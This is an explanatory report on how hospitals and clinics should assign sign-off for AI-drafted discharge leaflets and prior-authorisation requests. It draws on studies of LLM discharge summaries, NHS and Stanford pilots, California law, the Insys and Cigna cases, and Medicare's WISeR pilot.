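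## Discharge instructions: who can vouch for a document with several authors

A hospital mainly has to settle who should make or check the one decision in a medication order, but discharge instructions contain many decisions by different people. After an operation, the surgeon decides when the stitches come out, a dietitian may set the diet, the ward doctor decides the medicines and a clerk books the follow-up appointment. Probably nobody on the ward could write the whole document alone.

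A hospital could ask one discharging clinician to sign all the discharge instructions, because the patient takes home a single document and needs somebody to answer for it. Or it could ask for a separate signature on each part, because a doctor who knows little about wounds adds little by signing the wound advice. The choice mattered less when people wrote the parts, because each author had at least thought about their own. An AI agent can write the whole document, in which case there may be no part that a person has thought about.

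### The parts and the people who decide them

The table shows a common division of work. Smaller hospitals give more of these jobs to the same person.

| Part | Who usually decides it | What a signer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines list | The discharging prescriber, sometimes with a pharmacist's help | Current orders, what the patient took before admission, why anything changed |
| Warning signs | The discharging clinician or a specialist | Likely complications of the illness, the treatment and any new drug |
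| Wound, diet and activity advice | Surgeon, dietitian, physiotherapist or nurse | What the treatment involved and what the patient can manage at home |
| Appointments | The treating team, with a clerk to book them | Who should see the patient, how soon, and whether the booking exists |
| Pending results | The clinician who ordered each test | Which results are still to come and who will act on them |

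Pending test results are the easiest part to lose track of. A biopsy result may arrive a week after the patient has gone home, when the doctor who ordered the biopsy has moved to another ward. If the leaflet omits the test, the patient doesn't know to ask about it.

Discharge starts when a physician, or a nurse practitioner or physician assistant acting under hospital policy, decides that the patient can leave. In many hospitals a pharmacist then reconciles the medicines by comparing what the patient took at home, received on the ward and will take afterwards, and asks the prescriber about any difference without an obvious reason. Finally, a nurse goes through the instructions with the patient, often asks her to repeat the main points in her own words, and records the teaching.

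The nurse signs only for the teaching, but is often the last professional to read the leaflet and may be the only one to read it with the patient present.

### What the rules require

Medicare's rule on discharge planning, 42 CFR 482.43, requires hospitals to have an effective planning process that "focuses on the patient's goals and treatment preferences". A registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person must develop the plan or supervise its development. The plan covers care after hospital, such as home nursing or rehabilitation, so it is broader than a leaflet. The hospital must also send the necessary medical information to whoever takes over the patient's care.

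The final CMS rule on discharge planning, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Revisions to Requirements for Discharge Planning for Hospitals* (Federal Register, 2019), doesn't specify who should sign the patient's instructions. In 2015 CMS proposed that hospitals give patients going home a reconciled medicines list, written warning signs, and details of follow-up and pending tests, but it left these requirements out of the final version. American hospitals therefore have a good deal of freedom to decide who signs.

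CMS is more specific about the discharge summary for the next clinician. Its guidance for hospital inspectors makes the doctor in charge of the stay responsible for it. A covering doctor who knows the patient may write the summary at that doctor's request, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant may do so where state law allows. Whoever writes the summary signs it, and CMS expects a doctor who delegated the writing to sign as well to verify the content, so both signatures cover the whole document.

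In British hospitals, a resident doctor (the current term for a junior doctor) often writes the discharge summary for a consultant, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care. The resident may be in their first year after qualifying and may have first met the patient that morning. The consultant keeps overall responsibility but often doesn't read the summary before it goes out. If only one person signs, it may therefore be the team member who knows the patient least.

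The British discharge summary often serves as the patient's document too. According to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*, the finished letter goes to both the patient and her general practitioner (GP). The GP may then catch a wrong dose, but the patient may have taken it for several days by then.

### What AI drafts get wrong

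Researchers have mostly studied the discharge summary, and often only its narrative, which explains why the patient came in and what happened. But an agent that leaves a fact out of the summary may well leave it out of the patient's leaflet too.

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the notes from 100 hospital stays and compared its narratives with those that physicians had written. Fourteen hospital doctors checked both versions against the notes without knowing which was which. They found these errors in an average narrative:

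| Kind of error | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI's main weakness was leaving things out. It made up slightly less information than the physicians did, although that difference may be due to chance. Six of the AI's errors, including five omissions, could have caused permanent harm, compared with five of the physicians' errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) concluded that hospital doctors could reasonably use AI-generated narratives after human review.

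An omission is hard to catch by reading only the draft, because nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. The UCSF reviewers had the complete notes and had been told to look for errors. A doctor who signs ten discharges in a morning probably relies on memory, which helps only if the doctor has treated the patient. The UCSF reviewers mostly hadn't treated the patients whose cases they reviewed, because the researchers assigned them old, anonymised cases at random. The researchers also limited the study to stays of three to six days and left out patients who had moved between specialties. These limits made the work manageable but excluded the patients whose instructions come from several teams.

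Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* describes a study with a more favourable result. GPT-4o mini wrote about half of the summaries for 1,294 hospital stays, and clinicians had written the rest. Twelve doctors who routinely write summaries rated them without knowing which were AI drafts. They would have approved 92% of the AI versions with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' versions.

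The reviewers also rated the clinicians' summaries as more dangerous. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 51.5% of the clinicians' follow-up plans scored 3 or higher for potential harm, against 26.8% of the AI's. The London trial used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the UCSF study's GPT-4 Turbo, so a better model probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The London clinicians may have written worse summaries, perhaps in a hurry, and clinicians had helped to design the AI's prompt. Even so, more than a quarter of the AI's plans scored high enough for potential harm to need careful reading.

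Both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But neither study tested a separate medicines list, the part that matters most to Mrs Doyle. UCSF's researchers used only the narrative. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, which describes how the Imperial team built its system, covers the clinical summary and the plan.

The plan deserves particular attention because it is the part of a summary most like a discharge leaflet. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that when GPT-4 and an older model summarised 100 emergency visits, inaccuracies and inventions were most common in the plan. The notes may not settle what should happen next, which leaves a model more room to fill the gap with something plausible.

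Longer stays are more likely to involve several teams. In the Stony Brook study, where physicians preferred nearly all the AI summaries, patients had stayed for 7 to 21 days. UA.News reports that reviewers found fewer omissions in the AI versions than in the human versions, the opposite of the UCSF result. Family doctors also found the AI versions easier to explain to patients. These results are encouraging for complicated discharges, though the reviewers were again judging summaries.

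### Reviewers who had treated the patients

At Stanford Health Care, the AI drafts went to the doctors treating the patients. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that, from August 2025, 11 physicians on one unit received an email each morning with a draft for each of their patients. They could use the drafts or ignore them.

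TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the system covered 384 discharges over ten weeks, and the physicians used its text in 57% of them. They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They thought 88% of these drafts had no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later decided it posed no risk.

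Stanford University (2026) described the summaries as safe, which is a strong conclusion to draw from feedback on 100 drafts. The pilot is more useful for showing which omissions treating doctors noticed. Some drafts left out plans for stable, long-term conditions, and others didn't convey that the diagnosis was uncertain. A doctor who has discussed an uncertain diagnosis with the patient will notice if the draft makes it sound settled, but someone who doesn't know the patient may not.

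Mrs Doyle's atrial fibrillation is a stable, long-term condition, so an agent could easily leave out the plan for it and concentrate on whatever brought her into hospital.

Most other studies relied on reviewers who were probably strangers to the patient:

- For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, asked doctors to revise accounts of 100 randomly selected admissions. They changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. According to *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), the editors were ten resident doctors working under time limits.
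- In a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries for *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Both reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' versions but only 85.3% of the AI's, which were also less complete.
- In South Korea, six emergency doctors wrote notes for the same 50 cases with and without AI, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. AI-assisted notes were more complete than those the doctors wrote alone, scoring 4.23 out of 5 against 4.03. But the unedited AI drafts scored 4.34, so the doctors' edits seem to have removed some useful information.

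The Korean result suggests that editing can introduce omissions as well as fix them. Human review can still be worthwhile, because a doctor may have good reasons to cut a long draft. A nurse or pharmacist who compares the edited leaflet with the original draft could see what the doctor removed.

Reviewing a draft may also save less time than hospitals expect. Stanford's physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant, though nearly a third thought they had saved more than 15 minutes. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, eye doctors in Kyoto working on invented patient records saved about a minute per summary, which could also have been due to chance. If careful reading takes nearly as long as writing, asking five people to read the whole leaflet could take more time than the agent saves.

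### Versions written for patients

*Utilizing Generative Artificial Intelligence to Increase the Understandability of Inpatient Discharge Summaries* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2024) describes an earlier study at NYU Langone that is closer to the leaflet. A language model rewrote 50 discharge summaries for patients, lowering the reading level from about US eleventh grade to sixth grade. But physicians raised safety concerns in 18 of their 100 reviews, mostly because the model had left something out.

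Those physicians could check whether the new version matched the original summary, but if the original had the wrong dose of apixaban, an accurate rewrite would have it too.

*Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which patients, especially those with limited health literacy, reported understanding plain-language versions better. Clearer instructions help the many patients who struggle with the usual ones. They also make a wrong dose easier to follow, so someone who knows the right dose should check the simplified version as well as the original.

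### The NHS discharge tool

In the English health service, different contributors write different parts of a discharge summary, but the document still has a single sign-off. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, developed a tool that uses language models to draft these summaries. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the trust has used it since August 2025. By April 2026 it was also live at Central and North West London, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026).

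According to the minutes of an NHS England advisory group, the *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the AI tool drafts the letter's narrative from the patient's notes. Clinicians themselves write the explanation of medication changes, the summary of what staff told the patient, and the "safety netting" (advice on what to do if things get worse). A clinician then reviews, edits and finalises the whole letter.

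This is a sensible division because those three parts contain much of what a patient acts on at home. It would also have a good chance of catching the mistake in Mrs Doyle's case. Her doctor would have to write that the hospital had reduced her apixaban and explain why, and would find no obvious reason. A doctor who reads an AI agent's fluent explanation can accept it without going through that reasoning.

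But it is less clear which clinician signs. The Independent reports that "healthcare professionals responsible for the patient" review the document, while EMJ refers to the practitioner responsible for the patient. On a British ward, that could be the consultant or the resident doctor who writes on the consultant's behalf. The resident can't ask the AI what it left out, and may not know enough about the patient to notice the omission.

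Doctors' organisations have asked for more evidence. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the Royal College of General Practitioners, told Digital Health News that she wanted an independent safety evaluation, with tests in high-pressure settings, before a wider rollout. The British Medical Association had been assured that a human would sign off each letter but still worried about the speed of the rollout. At the April meeting, a representative of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, warned that clinicians might check less carefully as they got used to the tool.

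The tool's developers accept that risk. They plan to audit samples and add controls when review times or editing patterns suggest that clinicians aren't reading properly. They also report time savings of 30 to 40%, better summaries and no safety problems so far. These are the team's own findings, and NHS England had no quantitative data on patients' experience when the group met.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

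The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices to tell a patient when generative AI wrote a message about her clinical information, such as a discharge leaflet, and to explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a professional has reviewed the message.

Neither duty applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed the exemption among legislators' amendments to the bill. Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) adds that the law does not cover messages purely about scheduling or billing. The law would cover a leaflet that lists medicines as well as appointments.

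The exemption doesn't require the reviewer to have treated the patient or to know about every part of the message. A nurse who reads Mrs Doyle's leaflet could remove the need for the AI notice, though the nurse may have no way to tell that the dose is wrong. The law would also no longer require the hospital to explain how to reach a human, and a quick read seems too little to justify that. Most leaflets already include a telephone number, and a careful hospital would keep it.

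Separate signatures may not satisfy the exemption. Suppose a pharmacist reads the medicines list, a nurse the wound advice and a doctor the warning signs. All three are licensed, but none has read the whole communication. The hospital could argue that together they have reviewed it, but the law refers to a provider in the singular. The safest course would be for one licensed person to read the whole leaflet or for the hospital to keep the notice.

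California's two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the state's law on telling patients who wrote a message, and licensed hospitals and clinics face separate enforcement. But a hospital that has the wrong provider review a message may not have broken that law, so hospitals still have to decide for themselves who is competent to sign it.

### Mrs Doyle's leaflet

Suppose a pharmacist rejects the agent's order to halve Mrs Doyle's apixaban, so her prescription stays at 5 mg twice a day. The agent had already written her discharge leaflet, which still lists her dose as 2.5 mg twice a day. She has 5 mg tablets at home and may cut them in half.

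The mistake is now easier to find, because anyone who compares the leaflet with the order will see two different doses.

| Person | If one clinician signs the whole | If each part has its own signer |
|---|---|---|
| Discharging doctor | Can notice by comparing the leaflet with the current order | May sign only the warning signs and never read the dose |
| Pharmacist who rejected the order | Knows the right dose but may never see the leaflet | Signs the medicines list and would probably notice at once |
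| Nurse who teaches the patient | Can notice if the order or the tablets are to hand | Same |
| Mrs Doyle | May ask why the dose has changed, or assume a doctor changed it | Same |

The timing of the signature matters as much as who signs. If the doctor signs the leaflet at nine and the pharmacist rejects an order it relies on at ten, the signed leaflet is now wrong. Hospitals could prevent this by cancelling the signature whenever someone changes an order that affects the leaflet. The federal rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs already require a fresh review after such a change.

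A simpler safeguard is to have the software copy each dose from the current order into the leaflet. The pharmacist's correction would then reach the medicines list without anyone having to remember to copy it. This keeps the two documents consistent but doesn't check whether the order is right. If nobody had found Mrs Doyle's current weight, the software would have copied the incorrect 2.5 mg dose into the leaflet.

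### One signer for everything

A discharging doctor who signs the whole leaflet can catch contradictions and gaps that no specialist would see. The patient also knows whom to ask for, and questions can't get lost between departments.

The obvious objection is that this doctor may not know how long the stitches should stay in or whether the diet suits the patient's kidneys. Defenders can reply that doctors routinely rely on colleagues' advice. The signer doesn't need a surgeon's knowledge to copy a surgeon's instructions correctly, and can ring the surgeon if something looks odd.

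That reply works well when the surgeon wrote the wound advice. It is weaker when an AI agent wrote the advice, because the agent may have taken it from the surgeon's note or produced a sentence that merely suits most patients, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. Hospitals could require the draft to link each instruction to the note or order it came from. The Stanford system added citations to its summaries for a similar reason. If an instruction had no source, the doctor would have to ask whoever should have decided it.

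### A signature for each part

With separate signatures, a pharmacist checks the medicines list and a surgeon or nurse checks the wound advice, so each is more likely to spot a mistake. But the patient can't leave until the last person has signed. Someone who is ready to go home at ten may still be in bed at four because the dietitian is in a meeting.

More seriously, parts that each look right can still conflict. A heart specialist may tell a patient to limit her fluids while a urologist tells her to drink plenty. Both instructions are common, and each specialist could sign their own part in good conscience. A leaflet with five parts has ten pairs that might contradict each other, and no signer is responsible for comparing them.

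Mrs Doyle's leaflet could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent also wrote, in the account of her hospital stay, that doctors had lowered her blood thinner dose because of her age and weight. The pharmacist corrects the dose in the medicines list to 5 mg and signs the list. The doctor responsible for the account signs it before hearing about the correction. Mrs Doyle goes home with a leaflet that contradicts itself, although two qualified people have signed it.

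Split signing also leaves no one responsible for finding omissions. A pharmacist can check every drug on the list, but no signer has the job of noticing that a biopsy result was left out. This is a serious weakness because omissions were the most common error in both the UCSF and the Stanford drafts.

### Combining the two

Hospitals can get most of the benefit of both arrangements if the signatures mean different things. A pharmacist or prescriber would approve the medicines list against the current orders, and the surgical team would approve the wound advice after an operation. The discharging clinician would sign last, to confirm that the right person had approved each part, that the parts are consistent and that nothing important is missing. The clinician would not be claiming to have assessed the stitches personally.

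The last person to sign should have treated the patient, since someone who knows her is more likely to notice an omission. If that clinician has just come on shift, a handover could cover outstanding tests and medication changes. The nurse who explains the instructions to the patient also needs the power to stop the discharge and send the leaflet back, because the patient may then mention something none of the signers knew.

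One signature is enough for many discharges. If a patient spends three days under one medical team with pneumonia, for example, the same doctor may be able to judge every part of the leaflet. Most of the research concerns fairly short or simple stays like that one. The case for extra signers is strongest for patients treated by several teams, but researchers have barely tested AI-written instructions for them.

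## Prior authorisation: whether a submission is clerical or clinical work

A prior-authorisation request can have as many authors as a discharge leaflet, but the insurer who reads it has usually never met the patient and decides from the form and perhaps a few pages of the chart. A wrong entry can therefore determine whether the patient gets the drug and who pays for it.

Few people object to office staff filling in the patient's name and plan number, but people disagree about the rest of the form. Some treat the whole submission as clerical work, because the clinician made the medical decision when ordering the drug and the staff only pass it on. Others would let staff sign for the administrative details, but not for the statement that the patient needs this drug rather than a cheaper one.

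### From the order to the appeal

Prior authorisation starts when a prescriber orders something that the patient's plan won't pay for automatically. The clinic may not find out until the insurer rejects the pharmacy's claim. Staff then find the insurer's form or website, copy the details from the chart, attach notes and send the request. At the insurer, software or a nurse compares the request with the plan's criteria and may approve it at once. If the request doesn't seem to meet the criteria, a clinician normally reviews it before the insurer refuses it.

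After a refusal, the clinic can correct the request and send it again. The prescriber can also ask to argue the case with one of the insurer's clinicians in a "peer-to-peer" call, or can appeal. In Medicare's drug programme, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets the patient, or the prescriber on her behalf, ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan refuses again, the patient can go to an independent reviewer.

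Someone at the clinic also decides whether to appeal a refusal. In the American Medical Association's survey, 79% of physicians reported that patients abandon treatment because of authorisation difficulties. Letting a refusal stand can end a treatment just as cancelling the order would, but often nobody has to sign for it. A clinic could sensibly require the prescriber's agreement before staff close a refused request.

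### What the form contains

A request mixes identifiers and codes, facts from the chart, and a clinician's judgement that the patient needs the treatment.

Identifiers and codes include the patient's plan number, the prescriber's number, and the codes for the diagnosis and the drug. Staff who handle these every day are probably better at it than doctors. Mistakes in them can have serious consequences even though they aren't medical. For example, in a Medicare pilot called WISeR, a reviewing company can dismiss a request with an invalid Medicare number without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.

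Staff can check facts from the chart, such as test results, earlier treatments and their dates, by finding the original entry. AI systems sometimes misread these entries. Ye and colleagues report that software for extracting medical terms from notes often misses negations and misreads abbreviations. A note that a patient discussed a drug and decided against it could easily become a history of taking it.

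A prior-authorisation request sometimes needs information that isn't in the chart yet. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours for back pain injections. After the WISeR pilot began, his clinic asked him to make an extra trip to fill in a form about how he felt. Neither an AI system nor an office worker could have found that information in his old notes.

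The judgement that a patient needs the treatment is different, because staff can confirm that the doctor wrote it down but have no entry that would show whether the doctor was right.

Some entries require both fact and judgement. For example, many forms include a question about whether a cheaper drug "failed". Staff can find out that a patient took it for three weeks at a low dose and then stopped. The prescriber should decide whether three weeks was long enough to count as a failure, because that is a clinical question.

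### Who may ask and who must attest

Medicare's drug rules (42 CFR Part 423) already treat requests and attestations differently. The patient, her representative or her prescriber can ask the plan for a decision, and CMS's guidance also allows requests from office staff working under the prescriber's direction.

An exception to the plan's usual rules requires a statement from the prescriber that the preferred drug would work less well for the patient or would harm her. CMS allows the prescriber to give this statement orally or in writing, on a model form or in a letter, though the plan can require a written follow-up to an oral statement. If the request is urgent, the plan must give written notice of its decision within 24 hours of receiving the statement. The model form has traditionally had separate signature lines for the person making the request and the prescriber.

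State forms tend to separate clerical from clinical content less carefully. On California's standard form for drug requests, the prescriber attests that the information is true and accurate to the best of their knowledge, and accepts that the plan may audit it. The one attestation covers everything from the plan number to the medical reasons. Texas's standard form for health care services has a signature line for the requesting provider, marked "if required".

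Electronic requests will make it easier to send a form that nobody has read. CMS's 2024 rule, CMS-0057-F, applies to Medicare Advantage (the private plans that many Medicare patients choose), Medicaid and some other insurers. Since January 2026, most of them have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven days, and give a specific reason for any refusal. From January 2027, they must also let a clinic's record software check whether a treatment needs approval, retrieve the list of documents the plan requires, and submit the request.

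CMS's final rule excludes drugs, for which Medicare plans support a separate electronic standard. It mainly covers what insurers must build and how fast they must answer. It doesn't settle who at the clinic should take responsibility for a request an AI agent assembled from the chart.

### The case for letting staff sign the whole form

The best argument for staff sign-off is the amount of work that prior authorisation takes. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025, according to Becker's *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (2026). The Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers' Pledge* reports that practices complete an average of 40 requests per physician per week, which take physicians and staff 13 hours. That is about 20 minutes per request. Two in five physicians employ staff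 who work only on prior authorisation.

The association campaigns against prior authorisation, and these figures are physicians' own estimates. Insurers reported 11% fewer prior authorisations under a pledge they made in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*. But even if the true figure were half of what physicians report, few physicians would want to read every form.

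In the same survey, 95% of physicians also said that prior authorisation delays necessary care. A request that waits for a doctor's signature adds to that delay, even if the doctor changes nothing.

Supporters also point out that the insurer decides anyway. If a clinic overstates its case, somebody at the insurer can ask for the notes or refuse the request. Medicare doesn't treat a clinician's signature as proof. CMS quotes a rule in its instructions to claims reviewers that a signed certification does not by itself show that a patient medically needed an ambulance.

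This argument works better for judgements than for facts. An insurer's clinician can disagree with a doctor's reasons, but has to take much of the treatment history on trust. The insurer may notice that it never paid for the cheaper drug the patient supposedly tried, but it can't tell whether she took it before joining the plan, paid cash or used free samples.

The argument also fails when the insurer stops reviewing requests. In Washington state's part of the WISeR pilot, clinics with an average approval rate of at least 80% are exempt from review for a year, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). That is a sensible reward for accuracy, but during that year the clinic's own check is the only one before treatment.

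### When a false statement becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act is the main American law against cheating the federal government out of money. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement that matters to a claim. If a plan approved a drug because of a false treatment history, the clinic may have caused the pharmacy's claim to be false, even though the clinic doesn't bill Medicare for a drug that the patient collects from a pharmacy.

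"Knowingly" covers lying, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. A clinic begins to look reckless if it discovers that its AI system writes "tried" for drugs that patients have only discussed, and continues to send the drafts without reading them. The law allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Other fraud laws protect private insurers.

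A practice that sends 40 prior-authorisation requests per physician per week sends about 2,000 per physician a year. Even if its AI system misstated the treatment history in only one request in fifty, a hypothetical rate, the practice would send about 40 false histories per physician a year.

This is a strong argument for checking the facts, but a weaker one for requiring a physician to check them. A staff member who looks up the pharmacy record is more likely to catch a false statement that the patient has tried a drug than a physician who signs from memory. Whether the signer might also face a malpractice claim is a separate question.

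### The staff who posed as doctors' offices

Prior authorisation can go badly wrong when a request can be submitted without the clinician's involvement, as happened with Insys Therapeutics. The company sold Subsys, a fentanyl spray that the FDA approved in 2012 for cancer patients whose pain breaks through their usual opioids. Insurers generally required a cancer diagnosis before they would pay, but doctors prescribed much of the drug to people without cancer.

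So Insys set up a unit to obtain the approvals itself. Its employees phoned insurers and the companies that run drug plans, and let them believe the calls came from the doctor's office. They gave false diagnoses and said patients had tried other drugs when they had not. In 2017 investigators for a US Senate committee published a recording of a call about Sarah Fuller, a New Jersey woman who did not have cancer and who had died of an overdose in 2016.

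The unit's manager pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In 2019 a Boston jury convicted the company's founder, John Kapoor, and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy. Kapoor was later sentenced to five and a half years. Insys agreed to pay $225 million to settle federal investigations and filed for bankruptcy within days.

Unlike the Insys employees, an AI system that misreads a note isn't lying. But in both cases the insurer receives a clinical history from a person or system that didn't take it, and the clinician who did may never see what the insurer was told. If the plans had required each prescriber to confirm the diagnosis directly, many of these calls would have been useless to Insys.

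A clinician's signature wouldn't have stopped all of the false submissions. Insys also bribed doctors to prescribe the spray, mostly through fees for sham lectures, and a doctor who took the money might have signed a false diagnosis too. The case supports separating the submitter from the clinician and telling the insurer who the submitter is and whom they work for.

### Software that writes requests and appeals

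Current AI tools do much of what a prior-authorisation clerk does. Humata Health's system connects to a clinic's records, selects and sorts the relevant clinical information, packages it for the insurer and tracks the decision, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. The company wants 90% of requests to be "touchless", with people handling the complicated ones. Touchless requests still go out in the clinic's name, so someone must have agreed in advance to take responsibility for forms they won't see.

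The models' measured accuracy is better for writing the letters than for the facts behind them. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* gave three models prepared scenarios, so their high scores show that a model can write a good letter from a correct history, but don't show that it can find that history in ten years of notes.

Appeal letters need more clinical judgement than first requests because the writer must answer the insurer's reason for refusing. An AI system can quickly find a guideline that addresses that reason, but it may also draft a stronger argument than the prescriber would make. The prescriber should therefore read any appeal made in their name, even at a clinic where staff send the first request.

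Patients can also write their own appeals with AI tools, and some companies offer tools for this purpose. A patient who signs her appeal can attest to which drugs she has taken and how they made her feel, but not to medical necessity, so her letter will usually be more persuasive with a statement from her doctor.

### The insurer has to name a clinician

The law is vague about who at the clinic should sign a request but much more exact about who at the insurer may refuse it. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), a Medicare Advantage plan that expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or other suitable professional review the request. The reviewer needs expertise in the relevant field but does not always have to share the treating doctor's specialty.

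California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI but forbids the software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on those grounds. The blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Artificer Health, 2026) reports that Washington state's SB 5395 bars insurers from denying a request based on AI alone, and that Texas and Maryland have similar laws.

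| Rule | Who must act before a refusal | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 42 CFR 422.566(d) | Physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Review the request |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Make the decision about medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Review each case and use independent medical judgement |
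| Medicare's WISeR pilot | The reviewing company's clinician | Conduct a medical review and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria |

Arizona's wording is the most demanding, because a medical director may not rely solely on anybody else's recommendation. A director who glances at the software's conclusion and agrees would not meet this standard, though they would satisfy a rule that required only a signature.

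All four rules apply to refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. That makes sense, because a wrong refusal can harm the patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs money. A clinic can't copy this split directly, because all its requests are for approval. But it can borrow the idea that a rule should name both who must act and what they must do. "A clinician must sign" is easier to satisfy without thinking than "the prescriber must decide whether the cheaper drug would suit this patient".

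### Cigna's doctors and the button

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American insurer, had a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. PxDx compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. If Cigna didn't accept that diagnosis for the procedure, the claim went to a medical director to sign the denial. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who said, "We literally click and submit", and described doing 50 in ten seconds.

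Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work. At two minutes per claim, it would have taken about 10,000 hours.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told Hilton (*California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025) that PxDx is a simple sorting process that does not use AI. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra. The timing does distinguish PxDx from prior authorisation, but in both, the doctor's signature turns a computer's finding into a medical decision.

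Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he threw out the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also removed three patients whose claims, according to Cigna's evidence, had not gone through PxDx.

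But the judge let other patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them and broken California's unfair competition law. Their plan required a medical director to decide medical necessity. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as the judge put it. He found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language.

The judge based the ruling on the wording of a plan and had to assume at that stage that the patients' account was true. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

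By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining named patients proposed to ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Neither this court nor the one hearing a similar case in Connecticut had decided whether PxDx was lawful.

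An insurer could make the same argument against a clinic. If a form requires the prescriber to attest that a drug is necessary, and the prescriber approves 50 AI drafts in ten seconds, the insurer could say that the prescriber also signed without reviewing the requests.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself, used to require very little prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as epidural injections for back pain. Six companies, one in each state, use AI to review the requests.

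Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company normally has three days to decide, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. Before the company refuses a request on medical grounds, one of its clinicians must review it. The clinic can resubmit as often as it likes and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. It can also treat the patient without approval, submit the claim, and appeal when Medicare denies it.

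Critics object mainly to how CMS pays the companies. The companies can receive up to 20% of what Medicare saves by not paying for care, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. CMS says they have no incentive to wrongly refuse requests, because it monitors denials and can cut their payments or remove them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But the records EFF obtained show that a poor quality score reduces payment by only 5 to 10%. A company that would earn $100 from a refusal would still earn at least $90, unless the clinic won an appeal.

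Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was finished. Nobody had to sign those approvals, although they were the least examined decisions in the pilot.

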